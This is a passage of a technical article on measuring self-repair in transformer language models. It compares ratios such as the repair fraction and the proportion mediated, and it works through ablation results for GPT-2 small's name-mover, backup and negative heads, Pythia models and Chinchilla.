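Researchers in psychology and medicine who study indirect effects have had this trouble with ratios for decades. They often report the "proportion mediated", which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. With $I = T - D = -R$, this is

$$\frac{I}{T} = -\frac{R}{T}.$$

The proportion mediated divides the indirect effect by $T$ rather than $D$, so it differs from the repair fraction. The less common "ratio mediated" is closer to the repair fraction, because it divides the indirect effect by the direct effect and so equals $-R/D$. For the head with $D = 0.5$ and $T = 0.2$, the proportion mediated is −150% and the ratio mediated is −60%.

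The difference matters most when repair is strong. As repair approaches 100%, $T$ approaches zero and the proportion mediated becomes unstable, while the repair fraction remains stable as long as $D$ is large. Under partial repair, the direct and indirect effects also have opposite signs, so a "proportion" is meaningless. The R package *manymome* does not calculate it in that case, according to the paper describing the package.

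*Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models* (Miočević, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2017) tested both ratios on simulated data with known effects, running 1,000 replications for each combination of effect sizes and sample size. In the model with one intermediate variable, neither ratio became steadily less biased or less variable as the sample grew from 10 to 1,000. Both were acceptable with at least 500 observations and a medium or large direct effect. In a model with two intermediate variables, some confidence intervals for the ratio mediated were more than 2,000 units wide. Earlier work cited in the paper put the sample needed for unbiased estimates at about 500 for the proportion mediated and 5,000 for the ratio mediated.

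Those sample sizes don't apply to transformers. Researchers studying people see each participant under only one treatment and have to infer the effects from noisy groups, but an experimenter can run a model on the same prompt with and without the ablation. Two other findings do apply. The ratio with the direct effect in the denominator was the less reliable of the two, and small denominators caused most of the failures.

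Other work found the same weakness in the proportion mediated. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, which covers the use of genetic variants as natural experiments, reports implausible proportions in simulations with no true total effect, and very imprecise ones when the total effect was weak. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, found that over a third still reported the measure, including 21 papers with fewer than 500 participants. It warns that a large proportion can describe an effect too small to matter, and suggests giving the indirect effect with a confidence interval instead. For self-repair, the equivalent is $R$ in logits. Miočević and colleagues prefer to divide the indirect effect by the outcome's standard deviation when the outcome's units mean little to readers, but this is rarely necessary for logits.

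### What to report

A scatter plot of $D$ and $T$, with one point per prompt and lines at $T = D$ and $T = 0$, is the most useful thing a paper can show. It shows whether the repaired share changes with the direct effect, whether helpful and harmful prompts are mixed, and how many points lie near $D = 0$. Plotting each head isn't practical when there are many, but a table of averages can still include the spread and the worst case. Rushing and Nanda plotted individual heads alongside each layer's average for a similar reason. They also decided against a summary figure for repair by small groups of neurons, because slight changes in the experiment could have altered it.

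Any fraction should appear beside the average $D$ and $R$ in logits, as it does in the work of Gupta and colleagues. In Pythia-410M, later components restored about 108% of the loss when the ablation removed 0.8 logits. They restored about 80% when the team removed the ten strongest name-retrieving heads, which took out at least 1.3 logits in every model. Without the direct effects, these percentages would look like contradictory measurements of the same model.

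If a filter removes prompts, the paper should state the cutoff, the number removed and what happened on them. For the invented head, a full account would give averages of 0.72 logits for $D$, 0.41 for $T$ and 0.31 for $R$, with a ratio of means of 43%, and would state that a cutoff of 0.5 logits keeps three of the five prompts. The two excluded prompts contribute only 2.5% of the total direct effect but 17% of the total loss from removing the head, because later components added to the loss on both.

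## Removing a set of heads in GPT-2 small

The first known and best documented case of self-repair is in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model usually continues with "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains this behaviour with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three "name movers" attend from the end of the prompt to "Mary" and raise its logit, while two "negative name movers" lower it. Eight "backup name movers" have little effect in the intact model but raise the logit of "Mary" when the name movers are removed. Most of the remaining heads detect the repeated name and direct the name movers' attention away from it.

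The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A score of 2.57, the average in the experiment below, makes "Mary" about 13 times as likely as "John".

According to Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and choosing eight heads whose direct effect on the margin then passed a 2% threshold. The threshold applies to the effect after the removal, so a head that contributed just as much beforehand could also qualify.

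### Direct contributions before and after the removal

In the September 2026 version of their paper, Gong and colleagues set the outputs of the three name movers to zero on four samples of 96 prompts. The margin fell only from 2.574 to 2.290. They also measured the direct contribution of each group of heads to the margin in both runs. Subtracting the direct contributions of all the heads from the margin gives the contribution of everything else.

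| Part of the model | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| Eight backups | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| MLP layers, embeddings and biases | 0.261 | 0.218 | −0.043 |
| Margin | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

With zero ablation, the direct effect of the removal is just what the three heads contributed in the intact model:

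$$D = 2.519, \qquad T = 2.574 - 2.290 = 0.284, \qquad R = D - T = 2.235.$$

The repair fraction is 89%. The name movers directly supply nearly all of the margin, but someone who looked only at $T$ would conclude that they account for 11% of it.

The backups account for 1.113 of the 2.235 logits of repair, or about half. The total contribution of the other 133 heads changed by slightly more. It lowers the margin in the intact model and raises it after the removal, but Gong and colleagues report only the total, so the table doesn't show which heads changed. The combined contribution of the MLP layers, embeddings and biases hardly changes, though this could hide larger changes that cancel out.

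The table also doesn't show how much of the repair comes from normalization. Gong and colleagues calculated each contribution with the normalization scale of its own run, so any rescaling affects every row of the middle column. They don't report the ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$, but if the removal shrank the scale enough to make it 1.05, rescaling would account for $(1 - 1/1.05) \times 2.290$, or about 0.11 logits of the repair.

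### Copy suppression

Much of the change in the other 133 heads probably comes from the two negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, L10H7. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, this head attends back to the word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing that prediction makes "war" more likely. On ordinary web text, this behaviour alone reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

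The same behaviour produces self-repair on the name task. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the prompt, so the negative heads suppress it. Removing the name movers weakens this prediction, so the negative heads lower the logit of "Mary" by less. The negative heads act like the erasing MLP layers in Chinchilla, and no head takes over the name movers' function.

To divide the repair among heads, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's direct contribution to the margin before the ablation, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. The share of head $c$ is

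$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum covers all the heads after the name movers. The two negative heads had a combined share of 39%. McDougall and colleagues attribute nearly all of this to copy suppression, because the name movers controlled the negative heads' behaviour on this task.

If the same 39% share held in Gong and colleagues' experiment, the negative heads would account for about 0.89 of the 2.278-logit increase in the later heads' contributions. That would explain most of the 1.165 logits from the "other" heads and leave less than 0.3 for the remaining 131. This estimate is rough because the two experiments may not have removed the same heads in the same way. The text of McDougall and colleagues' paper describes removing all three name movers, but a figure caption mentions only those in layer 9. Still, 39% is close to the third of the repair that Gupta and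 colleagues attributed to suppressing heads in GPT-2 XL.

Shares calculated this way can be misleading when heads change in opposite directions. If three heads changed by 1.0, 0.8 and −0.8 logits, their shares would be 100%, 80% and −80%. The formula also leaves out MLP layers and normalization, so the 39% is a share of the net change in attention heads, not of $R$.

Backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers predict it, whereas negative heads attend more. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backups copy "Mary" more strongly. To test whether the backups were reacting to the prediction of "Mary" itself, McDougall and colleagues took the part of the name movers' output that points along the unembedding direction for "Mary" and deleted it from the input to later heads. This made little difference to most backups, so something else in the name movers' output must suppress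 them. McDougall and colleagues did not find out what.

### Freezing the backup heads

A head's direct contribution can grow without the growth mattering much to the final margin. To test how much it matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. Every other head could still respond. The further drop in the margin is

$$L = m(\text{name movers removed}) - m(\text{name movers removed, backups frozen}).$$

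Freezing every later component and the normalization scale would make this loss exactly $R$, because that would reproduce the frozen run that defines $D$. Freezing only the backups caused a loss of 0.57 logits, about a quarter of $R$, even though their direct contribution had grown by 1.113, half of $R$.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that other components compensate when the backups are frozen. Freezing the backups weakens the signal for "Mary", so the negative heads have less to suppress, and heads outside the documented eight may copy the name more strongly. If so, 1.113 is close to the direct effect of freezing the backups, and 0.57 is the total effect. The difference of about 0.54 logits would be self-repair in response to the freezing, or roughly 49% of the direct effect.

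Gong and colleagues did not test this explanation. They could do so by freezing the negative heads along with the backups, much as Gupta and colleagues did in Pythia-1B, and checking whether the loss rises towards 1.1.

Normalization could explain a little of the gap, since part of the backups' apparent growth may come from the smaller scale in the ablated run. A scale ratio of 1.05 would account for 0.08 of their 1.680 logits, and explaining the whole gap would take a ratio of about 1.5. Gong and colleagues fixed the scale when searching for backup heads, but they don't report how this changes the 1.113 or the 0.57. The gap is also too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, since the standard deviation across the four samples was 0.09 for the freezing loss and 0.15 for the backups' contribution after the removal.

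Other sets of eight heads gave very different losses:

| Heads frozen after removing the name movers | Margin lost | Documented backups in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Largest growth in ablation effect | 0.90 | 4 |
| Activity most correlated with the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |
| Highest importance by a gradient method (AtP*) | 1.36 | 0 |
| Random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

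The set chosen by the gradient method contained none of the eight documented backup heads, but freezing it reduced performance more than twice as much as freezing those eight. Other heads must therefore do a large part of the repair.

A large loss does not show that the frozen heads are backups, because freezing a negative head can also cause one. The frozen head keeps suppressing "Mary" at full strength after most of the signal for "Mary" has gone. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by growth in direct contribution, the top eight repeatedly included the negative head L10H7, and freezing them caused a loss of 1.62 logits. They also warn that the losses for separate sets need not add up to $R$, because freezing one set changes how the heads outside it respond.

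### Why single-head effects do not add up

Gong and colleagues also removed heads one at a time, added up the drops in the margin and compared the sum with the drop from removing the same heads together.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint effect / sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

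For a random set of the same size, the two figures were about equal. Removing either the name movers or the backups does little damage because the other group still supplies the name, but removing both does nearly twice the damage predicted from the single effects.

The difference is an interaction effect. For two groups $A$ and $B$,

$$T(A \text{ and } B) = T(A) + T(B) + X,$$

so $X = 1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$ logits. The interactions within each group are slightly negative, at −0.02 for the name movers and −0.07 for the backups. The excess over 0.67 therefore comes entirely from the interaction between the groups.

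$X$ is also how much one group's effect changes when the other group is removed first. Removing the backups causes a loss of 0.30 logits in the intact model and 1.02 after the name movers are removed. The difference, 0.72, is a third measure of how much more the backups matter without the name movers, compared with 1.11 from their direct contribution and 0.57 from freezing.

Direct effects add up when the scale is fixed, so the repair after removing all eleven heads is their combined direct effect, $2.519 + 0.567 = 3.086$ logits, minus the total effect of 1.30. Removing all eight documented backups did not prevent self-repair in this circuit, since the rest of the model still restored 1.79 logits, or 58% of the direct loss.

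Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of the equation. The effect of removing a set of components equals the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger subset. Eleven heads have 2,036 interaction terms, and a researcher can't measure any of them by removing heads one at a time.

Heads interact, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on what the others are doing, because later layers respond nonlinearly to their input. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show this with head L9H9, the name mover with the largest effect in one of their two tests. They paired each original prompt with a version that has three different names and so lacks the repetition that normally identifies the answer.

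The margin fell by 0.294 when they ran the model on the original prompt but gave L9H9 its output from the altered one, and rose by 2.575 when they ran the model on the altered prompt but gave L9H9 its output from the original. Both changes come from switching L9H9 between the same two outputs, but the rest of the model was processing a different prompt in each case. The interaction is $0.294 - 2.575 = -2.281$ logits. Other heads can largely make up for the loss of L9H9 on the original prompt, but on the altered prompt they provide much less of what its output adds to the margin.

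It is tempting to read the 2.575 as $D$ and the 2.281 as $R$. However, Vaidyanathan and colleagues left later components free to respond in both tests, so both measurements are total effects. (The 2.575 is also unrelated to the intact margin of 2.574 in the other experiment.)

They then measured how much removing the three name movers changed each head's total effect, again using outputs from the altered prompts.

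| Head | Documented role | Effect with name movers | Effect without name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | Backup | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | 0.27 | +1.52 |

Two more backups, L10H6 and L11H9, gained 0.10 and 0.07. But L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 changed by at most 0.02, even though they are among the four backups that behave most like name movers. These three heads help the model about as much with the name movers present as without them, so they are hardly backups in the usual sense. L9H0's output can't respond to the removal, because all three name movers are in its own layer or the next one.

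The biggest change was in L10H7, which isn't on the list of backups. Removing it from the intact model raises the margin by 1.25, because it suppresses "Mary". Once the name movers are removed, the head itself raises the margin slightly. This fits the 39% that McDougall and colleagues attributed to the negative heads, and is another sign that suppression accounts for much of the repair.

Interactions can also make a larger removal less harmful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the 26 heads of the whole circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the margin by 1.44 logits when the circuit is intact. When the circuit is removed, they push the model towards the wrong name, so removing them as well raises the margin by about 1.1.

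### Growth or ratio

In their search for backups, Gong and colleagues measured each head's ablation effect as $E$, the average squared change in the model's logits, weighted by the probabilities the intact model gives to each word. If $E_0$ is the head's effect in the intact model and $E_1$ its effect after the removal of the name movers, the two scores they compared were

$$\text{growth} = E_1 - E_0, \qquad \text{amplification ratio} = \frac{E_1}{E_0} = 1 + \frac{\text{growth}}{E_0}.$$

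("Amplification" here means an increase in the head's own ablation effect, not later components making a loss worse.) The choice is like the one between the repair difference and the repair fraction. Here are three invented heads:

| Head | $E_0$ | $E_1$ | Growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet backup | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Important head, slightly more important afterwards | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
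| Nearly irrelevant head | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.0019 | 20 |

Ranking the heads by growth puts the important head above the quiet backup head. Ranking them by the ratio corrects this, but it puts the nearly irrelevant head first because its $E_0$ is so small.

On the real heads, the ratio had the slightly higher AUC, and its top eight contained 5.75 of the documented backups on average, compared with 4.0 for growth. The two methods came out about even when Gong and colleagues tested what the selected heads do:

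| Test of each method's top eight heads | Growth | Ratio | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the circuit's response to losing the name movers, after adding the heads (logits) | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Difference in margin from removing the documented backups instead (logits) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.24 |
| Difference in the output distribution from removing the documented backups instead (KL divergence) | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

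Gong and colleagues describe growth as closely matching the removal of the documented backups. That seems generous, because the average difference of 0.99 logits is large compared with the drop of 1.30 from removing all eleven heads, and random heads did only somewhat worse.

They preferred growth to the ratio because it avoids small denominators, fits a mathematical decomposition, and can be applied unchanged to other mechanisms. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interactions with the name movers, separately and in combination. This decomposition is a weak reason to prefer growth, because growth is a difference between squared effects and so isn't itself a sum of interactions, and because the ratio uses the same two measurements.

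The wider test covered four kinds of heads and twelve combinations of heads and prompts. It compared each remaining head's growth with the loss from freezing that head alone. The rank correlation between the two was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). Growth may be useful for finding candidates for closer study, but it is a poor measure of how much of the repair each head provides.

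### Head L9H9 during fine-tuning

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, the repair difference for L9H9 rose steadily and then jumped during fine-tuning on the name task. This rise alone doesn't show that later components restored a larger fraction of the loss, because that fraction also depends on how quickly $D$ grew.

There is good evidence that $D$ grew a lot. The average margin was 3.55 in the original model, 11.56 after three passes through the training data and 26.83 after 100. The direct contributions of individual heads, including L9H9, also rose. L10H10, one of the documented backups, increased its contribution from 0.4 to 1.8 after three passes and began to behave like an ordinary name mover.

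The repair fraction rises only if $R$ grows by a larger percentage than $D$. Suppose a head starts with a direct effect of 1 logit, and later components restore 0.8. If fine-tuning triples the direct effect, a larger $R$ could mean any of the following:

| Stage | $D$ | $T$ | $R$ | $R/D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 80% |
| After, less complete repair | 3.0 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 60% |
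| After, same fraction | 3.0 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 80% |
| After, more complete repair | 3.0 | 0.15 | 2.85 | 95% |

The fraction is unlikely to rise much because repair in the original model is already high. When Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers, later components restored 89% of the direct loss. If the fraction for L9H9 also started near that level, $R$ could grow by only about an eighth without over-repair or an increase in $D$. A much larger rise in $R$ would probably come mostly from an increase in $D$.

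The changes in other heads could have raised or lowered the fraction. Fine-tuning strengthened the negative heads, so each logit lost from L9H9 may have led to a larger drop in suppression, which would raise the fraction. But L10H10 already contributed strongly in the fine-tuned model and may have had less left to add when L9H9 was missing, which would lower it. The paper suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads explain the rise in $R$, but it didn't test either explanation.

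Plotting $D$ and $T$ alongside $R$ would largely show why $R$ jumped. If $D$ jumped at the same point in training, the head had simply begun to contribute more. If $D$ stayed level, later components had begun to restore a larger share of the loss.

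## Components whose total effect exceeds their direct effect

Name movers in GPT-2 small act mainly on the output, so the main question about them is how much other heads compensate when they are removed. Other components act mainly through later layers, and removing one can have a total effect $T$ larger than its direct effect $D$. The repair difference $R = D - T$ is then negative. If $D$ is positive, this means that the score falls further when later components can change in response to the removal.

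McGrath and colleagues found that the early layers of Chinchilla 7B had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Every later layer receives an early layer's output as part of its input. McGrath and colleagues write that components inside a circuit generally have large indirect effects, while those at its end have large direct effects.

The heads that steer the name movers' attention in the name task are a more specific example. These steering heads affect the margin mainly by making the name movers copy "Mary" instead of "John". If removing them made the name movers attend equally to both names, much of the intact margin, which was 2.57 logits in the experiment by Gong and colleagues, could disappear. The steering heads would then have a direct effect near zero but a large total effect, unless other heads made up some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda suggest that tasks like steering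 may be too complex for several layers to duplicate, which would leave the model with little to replace the steering heads.

### What a repair fraction of −20 means

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.05 logits and a total effect of 1.05. Then $R = -1$ and the repair fraction $R/D$ is −20. The table varies the direct effect but keeps the extra loss at 1 logit.

| $D$ | $T$ | $R$ | $R/D$ | $-R/T$ |
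|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.00 | −1 | −1 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 1.10 | −1 | −10 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | −1 | −20 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | −1 | −100 | 99% |
| −0.05 | 0.95 | −1 | 20 | 105% |

Later components add the same loss in every row, so the fraction varies only because $D$ does. We can infer little from a value of −20 except that the direct effect was small. The last head is almost the same as the one with $D = 0.05$, but its fraction of +20 looks like enormous over-repair.

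The right-hand column is the proportion mediated. It is a true share when $T > D > 0$, because the direct and indirect effects then have the same sign and $T$ can't be close to zero unless both are tiny. For the head with $D = 0.05$, 95% of the loss came through later components or normalization. Together with $R$ in logits, this percentage describes the head much better than −20 does.

The extra loss in the logit must come from lower direct contributions by later components or from a change in the normalization scale. Listing those changes shows where the loss occurred, but further tests are needed to explain it.

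### Later components needed the output

A later component may be unable to do its usual job without the ablated output, as with the name movers and the steering heads. To test this, one can ablate the steering head and freeze the name movers at their clean outputs. If the name movers' response caused the extra loss, $T$ should fall from 1.05 to about 0.05. If freezing only their attention patterns also removes the extra loss, the name movers needed the steering head's output to find the right name, rather than as content to copy.

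The opposite test removes the component's output from the input of the chosen later heads and leaves it in place everywhere else. If those heads depend on it directly, this cut alone should reproduce the extra loss. Gupta and colleagues used such a cut to study backup heads. Removing the name-retrieving heads entirely made the selected backups contribute more to the correct name, but removing the retrieving heads' output only from the backups' inputs barely changed their contribution or slightly lowered it. The change that activates these backups therefore seems to reach them through other components. A cut that has no effect rules out only the direct path, because breakage could also reach the later heads through other components.

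### Later components reinforce the signal

A later component may also add to the signal that an earlier one writes. Suppose an earlier head contributes $x$ to the correct token's logit, and a later head responds by adding $gx$. Removing the earlier head removes both contributions, so

$$D = x, \qquad T = (1 + g)x, \qquad R = -gx.$$

Reinforcement is erasure with the sign reversed. The repair fraction is meaningful here because it equals minus the strength of the reinforcement, so if $g = 0.7$, the fraction is −0.7 on every prompt. A roughly constant negative fraction across prompts with sizeable direct effects is therefore a sign of reinforcement, whereas the loss from a missing steering signal needn't depend on the direct effect $D$.

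A more direct test removes only the part of the earlier head's output that points along the correct token's unembedding direction, and only from the inputs of later components. McDougall and colleagues did this to see what suppresses the backup name movers. If the score falls by about $T - D$, later components were reinforcing the prediction itself. If it barely changes, they were using another part of the head's output.

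Ahmad and colleagues measured reinforcement in four language models judging whether statements were true. They weakened the signal from one or two neurons that carry the verdict and recorded how much each of 81 later units, such as single neurons, contributed to the correct answer. For 68 units, the contribution changed reliably with the strength of the signal. As the signal weakened, the contribution rose in 52 of these units, which they call counterweights, and fell in the other 16, which they call relays.

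Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units because these units promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They warn that the ratio is specific to this selection, so the 16 relays don't mean that a quarter of all later units reinforce earlier ones. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, all seven heads that showed the same kind of regular response were counterweights. A relay also doesn't imply that $T$ is larger than $D$ for the neuron upstream. If removing the signal lowers a relay's direct contribution by 0.4 logits and raises a counterweight's by 0.6, the two together repair 0.2 logits.

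Rushing and Nanda found a related behaviour in single heads when they added a head's output back into its own input. In "self-reinforcing" heads, the direct effect rose in proportion to the amount added, and in "self-repressing" heads it fell. A self-reinforcing head would presumably also respond to a similar signal from an earlier head, and would contribute less when that earlier head is ablated. But the experiment strengthened a signal rather than removing one, so it doesn't establish how much reinforcement adds to the loss from an ablation.

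### The ablation disrupts later computation

Even if later components don't need what the removed head computed, the activations that replace its output may disrupt them. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can produce a set of activations that no input would produce, and that models aren't trained to respond sensibly to it. They raise this as a reason to distrust apparent repair, but it is equally a reason to distrust apparent breakage.

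Changing the type of ablation helps distinguish disruption from a real need for the output. The table gives the expected extra loss, $T - D$, if only one of these causes is present. "Information" means whatever the later components might need, such as which name to avoid.

| Replacement output | Later components need the information | The ablation disrupts later components |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Large | Large |
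| Taken from a prompt with different information | Large | Small |
| Taken from a prompt with the same information | Small | Small |

The test in the middle row distinguishes the two explanations. If zero ablation gives $D = 0.05$ and $T = 1.05$, but resampling from prompts with different information gives $D = 0.05$ and $T = 0.25$, most of the extra loss probably came from the unusual activations that zero ablation caused. The experimenter has to measure $D$ again for each replacement because $D$ can change too.

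This test is imperfect. An output from a prompt in which "Mary" is the repeated name could steer the name movers towards "John", which does more harm than removing the signal. Each resampled output is natural by itself, but its combination with the other activations may not be. McGrath and colleagues used resample ablation, so the large total effects in Chinchilla's early layers can't come from replacing outputs with zeros. Misleading information or unnatural combinations could still contribute.

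One can also ablate other heads that disturb the model by a similar amount. If the same later components deteriorate, they are probably reacting to the disturbance rather than to the loss of particular heads. Gong and colleagues used a control like this for backup heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the documented backups. The AUC of the search fell from about 0.94 to 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so the backups were not simply reacting to the size of the disturbance.

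### The normalization scale moves the other way

Ablation usually shrinks the normalization scale, which raises a positive logit and looks like repair. If the scale grows instead, the logit falls. For example, a head with no later components might have a direct effect of 0.05 on a clean logit of 10. If $\sigma/\sigma' = 0.98$, $R$ is about −0.2 and the total effect is 0.25, five times the direct effect, even though no other component has changed.

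The scale can grow when the head's output points against the rest of the residual stream, or when the replacement is longer than the original output or better aligned with the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda measured a Pythia-160M head on the tokens where its direct effect was highest, and the scale failed to shrink on at most about 9% of them. The scale might grow more often on tokens where the head opposes the rest of the model.

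Normalization is unlikely to explain an extra loss of one logit from a single head. To reduce a clean logit of 10 by that much, the normalization scale would have to grow by 11%. The last-layer head that Rushing and Nanda use to illustrate a large effect changed the scale by around 5%.

A smaller scale can also add to the loss if the remaining score is negative, because dividing by a smaller number makes the score more negative. This matters for scores that can easily fall below zero, such as the margin between two names. In GPT-2 XL, the normalization term turned slightly negative after Gupta and colleagues had removed about 140 heads. A larger scale is the more likely reason, because the average margin stayed positive throughout their graph.

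Repeating the ablation with the final normalization's scale fixed at its clean value removes any extra loss that came from that normalization. Each layer also normalizes its own input, so excluding all such effects requires fixing those scales too.

### Downstream breakage and other names

Rushing and Nanda's formula allows negative values, but they do not treat every negative value as negative self-repair. When $D$ is positive and $R$ is negative, they call the result "downstream breakage", because the ablation makes later components perform worse. They mention this case but do not study it.

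The name "downstream breakage" fits a name mover that has lost the signal that steers its attention, or a layer disrupted by a vector of zeros. It fits reinforcement less well, because a relay that contributes less when its input is weaker is working exactly as it does in the intact model. The term is therefore best used as a label for the inequality $T > D > 0$, without assuming a cause.

"Amplification" and "anti-self-repair" are informal words for this case, not established terms. "Amplification" already has several other meanings in this literature. Gong and colleagues' amplification ratio measures how much a backup head's ablation effect grows when the main heads are missing. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* uses "circuit amplification" to mean that fine-tuning strengthens a circuit. Rushing and Nanda use the word for a form of repair when they describe LayerNorm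 as amplifying the existing logits. "Anti-self-repair" is easy to confuse with their term "anti-erasure", which also names a kind of repair.

Some work doesn't put these components in a separate category. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Repair Themselves*, which studies transformers that predict missing labels in tables, sorts its measurements into "redundant", "repaired" and "others". A layer whose total effect is well above its direct effect falls into "others", along with everything else that is neither redundant nor repaired. That group makes up 20% to 73% of the measurements, depending on the model.

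### One signed scale for repair and breakage

Gupta and colleagues measure repair and added harm on one scale, counting responses that offset the loss as positive and those that increase it as negative. Together, these responses account for the whole gap between $D$ and $T$. The alternative is to report repair and added harm separately.

Using a single scale for positive and negative values of $R$ keeps averages unbiased. Suppose later components have no consistent response to an ablation, but side effects make $R$ equal to 0.2 logits on half the prompts and −0.2 on the other half. The average is correctly zero. A researcher who excluded the negative values because they "aren't repair" would report 0.2 logits of repair, and one who set them to zero would report 0.1, though both figures would come entirely from noise.

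The argument against a single scale is that the effects of different mechanisms can cancel. $R = 0$ may mean that no component responded, or that a backup head restored one logit while a head that depended on the missing output contributed one logit less.

Something like this probably happens in the larger Pythia models. After removing the name-retrieving heads, Gupta and colleagues also froze the heads whose responses had helped most, along with two heads that normally suppress the predicted name. The table gives the results for the three largest models.

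| Model | $D$ | $T$, all later components free | $R$ | $T$, helpful and suppressing heads frozen | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 0.412 | 1.770 | −0.882 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.268 | 0.905 | −0.076 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.270 | 1.018 | −0.167 |

When every later component could respond, all three models showed partial repair. With the two groups frozen, the total effect was larger than the direct effect in all three models, and twice as large in Pythia-2.8B. The components that were not frozen must have added to the loss, by themselves or through normalization. Freezing some heads changes the input to the rest, so the −0.882 is not the exact amount of breakage hidden in the original result.

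Results from Pythia-12B also hint at cancellation. The combined contribution of its responding attention heads, excluding the suppressing ones, rose by only 0.07 logits, yet freezing only the helpful responders increased the loss by about 0.30. Gupta and colleagues selected 34 heads as helpful responders in this model, compared with one in Pythia-1B. They suggest that a response spread over so many heads may include changes that oppose one another, but they have not tested this. Rushing and Nanda found a similar pattern in the final MLP layer, where many neurons changed slightly in opposite directions, so the few most helpful neurons could appear to restore more than the whole layer did.

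Information theory has an older version of this problem. Two sources of information are redundant if either can replace the other, and synergistic if they are informative only in combination. Interaction information, a standard measure, puts redundancy and synergy on one signed scale. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) shows that this measure can be zero when the two are present in equal amounts, and splits it into nonnegative parts. A backup head is roughly redundant with the head it replaces, and a name mover's dependence on its steering heads resembles synergy.

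*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of scores that assign one signed number to each pair of inputs. Its main example has three binary inputs and an output of 1 when an odd number of them are 1, so knowing only two inputs gives no information about the output. Some standard scores give every pair a zero, which misses the interaction. Others give pairs a value of 1/4 or −1/4, as if they interacted without the third input. Aghilar and colleagues report redundancy and synergy separately. Their proof concerns this example and not self-repair, so it supports caution about signed summaries but doesn't rule out $R$.

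The same split is possible for an ablation with the scale fixed. Let $R^+$ be the sum of all increases in later components' direct contributions, and $R^-$ the sum of all decreases, counted as a positive number. Then

$$R = R^+ - R^-.$$

If three later heads change by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.8 logits, then $R$ is only 0.1, but $R^+$ is 0.9 and $R^-$ is 0.8. However, $R^+$ and $R^-$ depend on how finely the researcher divides the model. If these heads formed one layer, measuring only the layer would give $R^+ = 0.1$ and $R^- = 0$. Random variation also inflates both $R^+$ and $R^-$. $R$ does not depend on how the later components are divided, so it is better for averaging and for comparing studies. $R^+$ and $R^-$ are useful alongside it, provided that the researcher states whether they were calculated over layers, heads or neurons.

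$R^+$ includes both the effect of a suppressing head that suppresses less and the effect of a backup that takes over. $R^-$ includes both lost steering and weaker reinforcement. The cause therefore can't be identified from either number.

### When the direct effect is negative

For a component that lowers the score, $T > D$ means repair instead of breakage. A head with $D = -0.5$ and $T = -0.2$ is partly repaired. If $T = -0.7$ instead, later components had been adding to the head's harmful effect, for example by copying a wrong name that the head promoted.

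A count of cases with $T > D$ therefore mixes breakage of helpful components with repair of harmful ones. A count of cases with $D > T$ has the same problem. McGrath and colleagues found $D > T$ for most prompts and layers, but many of Chinchilla's later MLP layers lowered the answer's logit. For those layers, $D > T$ means removing the layer raised the logit by more than its direct effect predicts.

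One remedy is to multiply $R$ by the sign of $D$. The product is positive when later components oppose the direct effect of the removal and negative when they add to it. For the head with $T = -0.2$, the product is −0.3 × −1 = 0.3, and for the head with $T = -0.7$, it is 0.2 × −1 = −0.2. Adding these products over prompts and dividing by the sum of the absolute direct effects gives the average weighted by $|D|$ described earlier.

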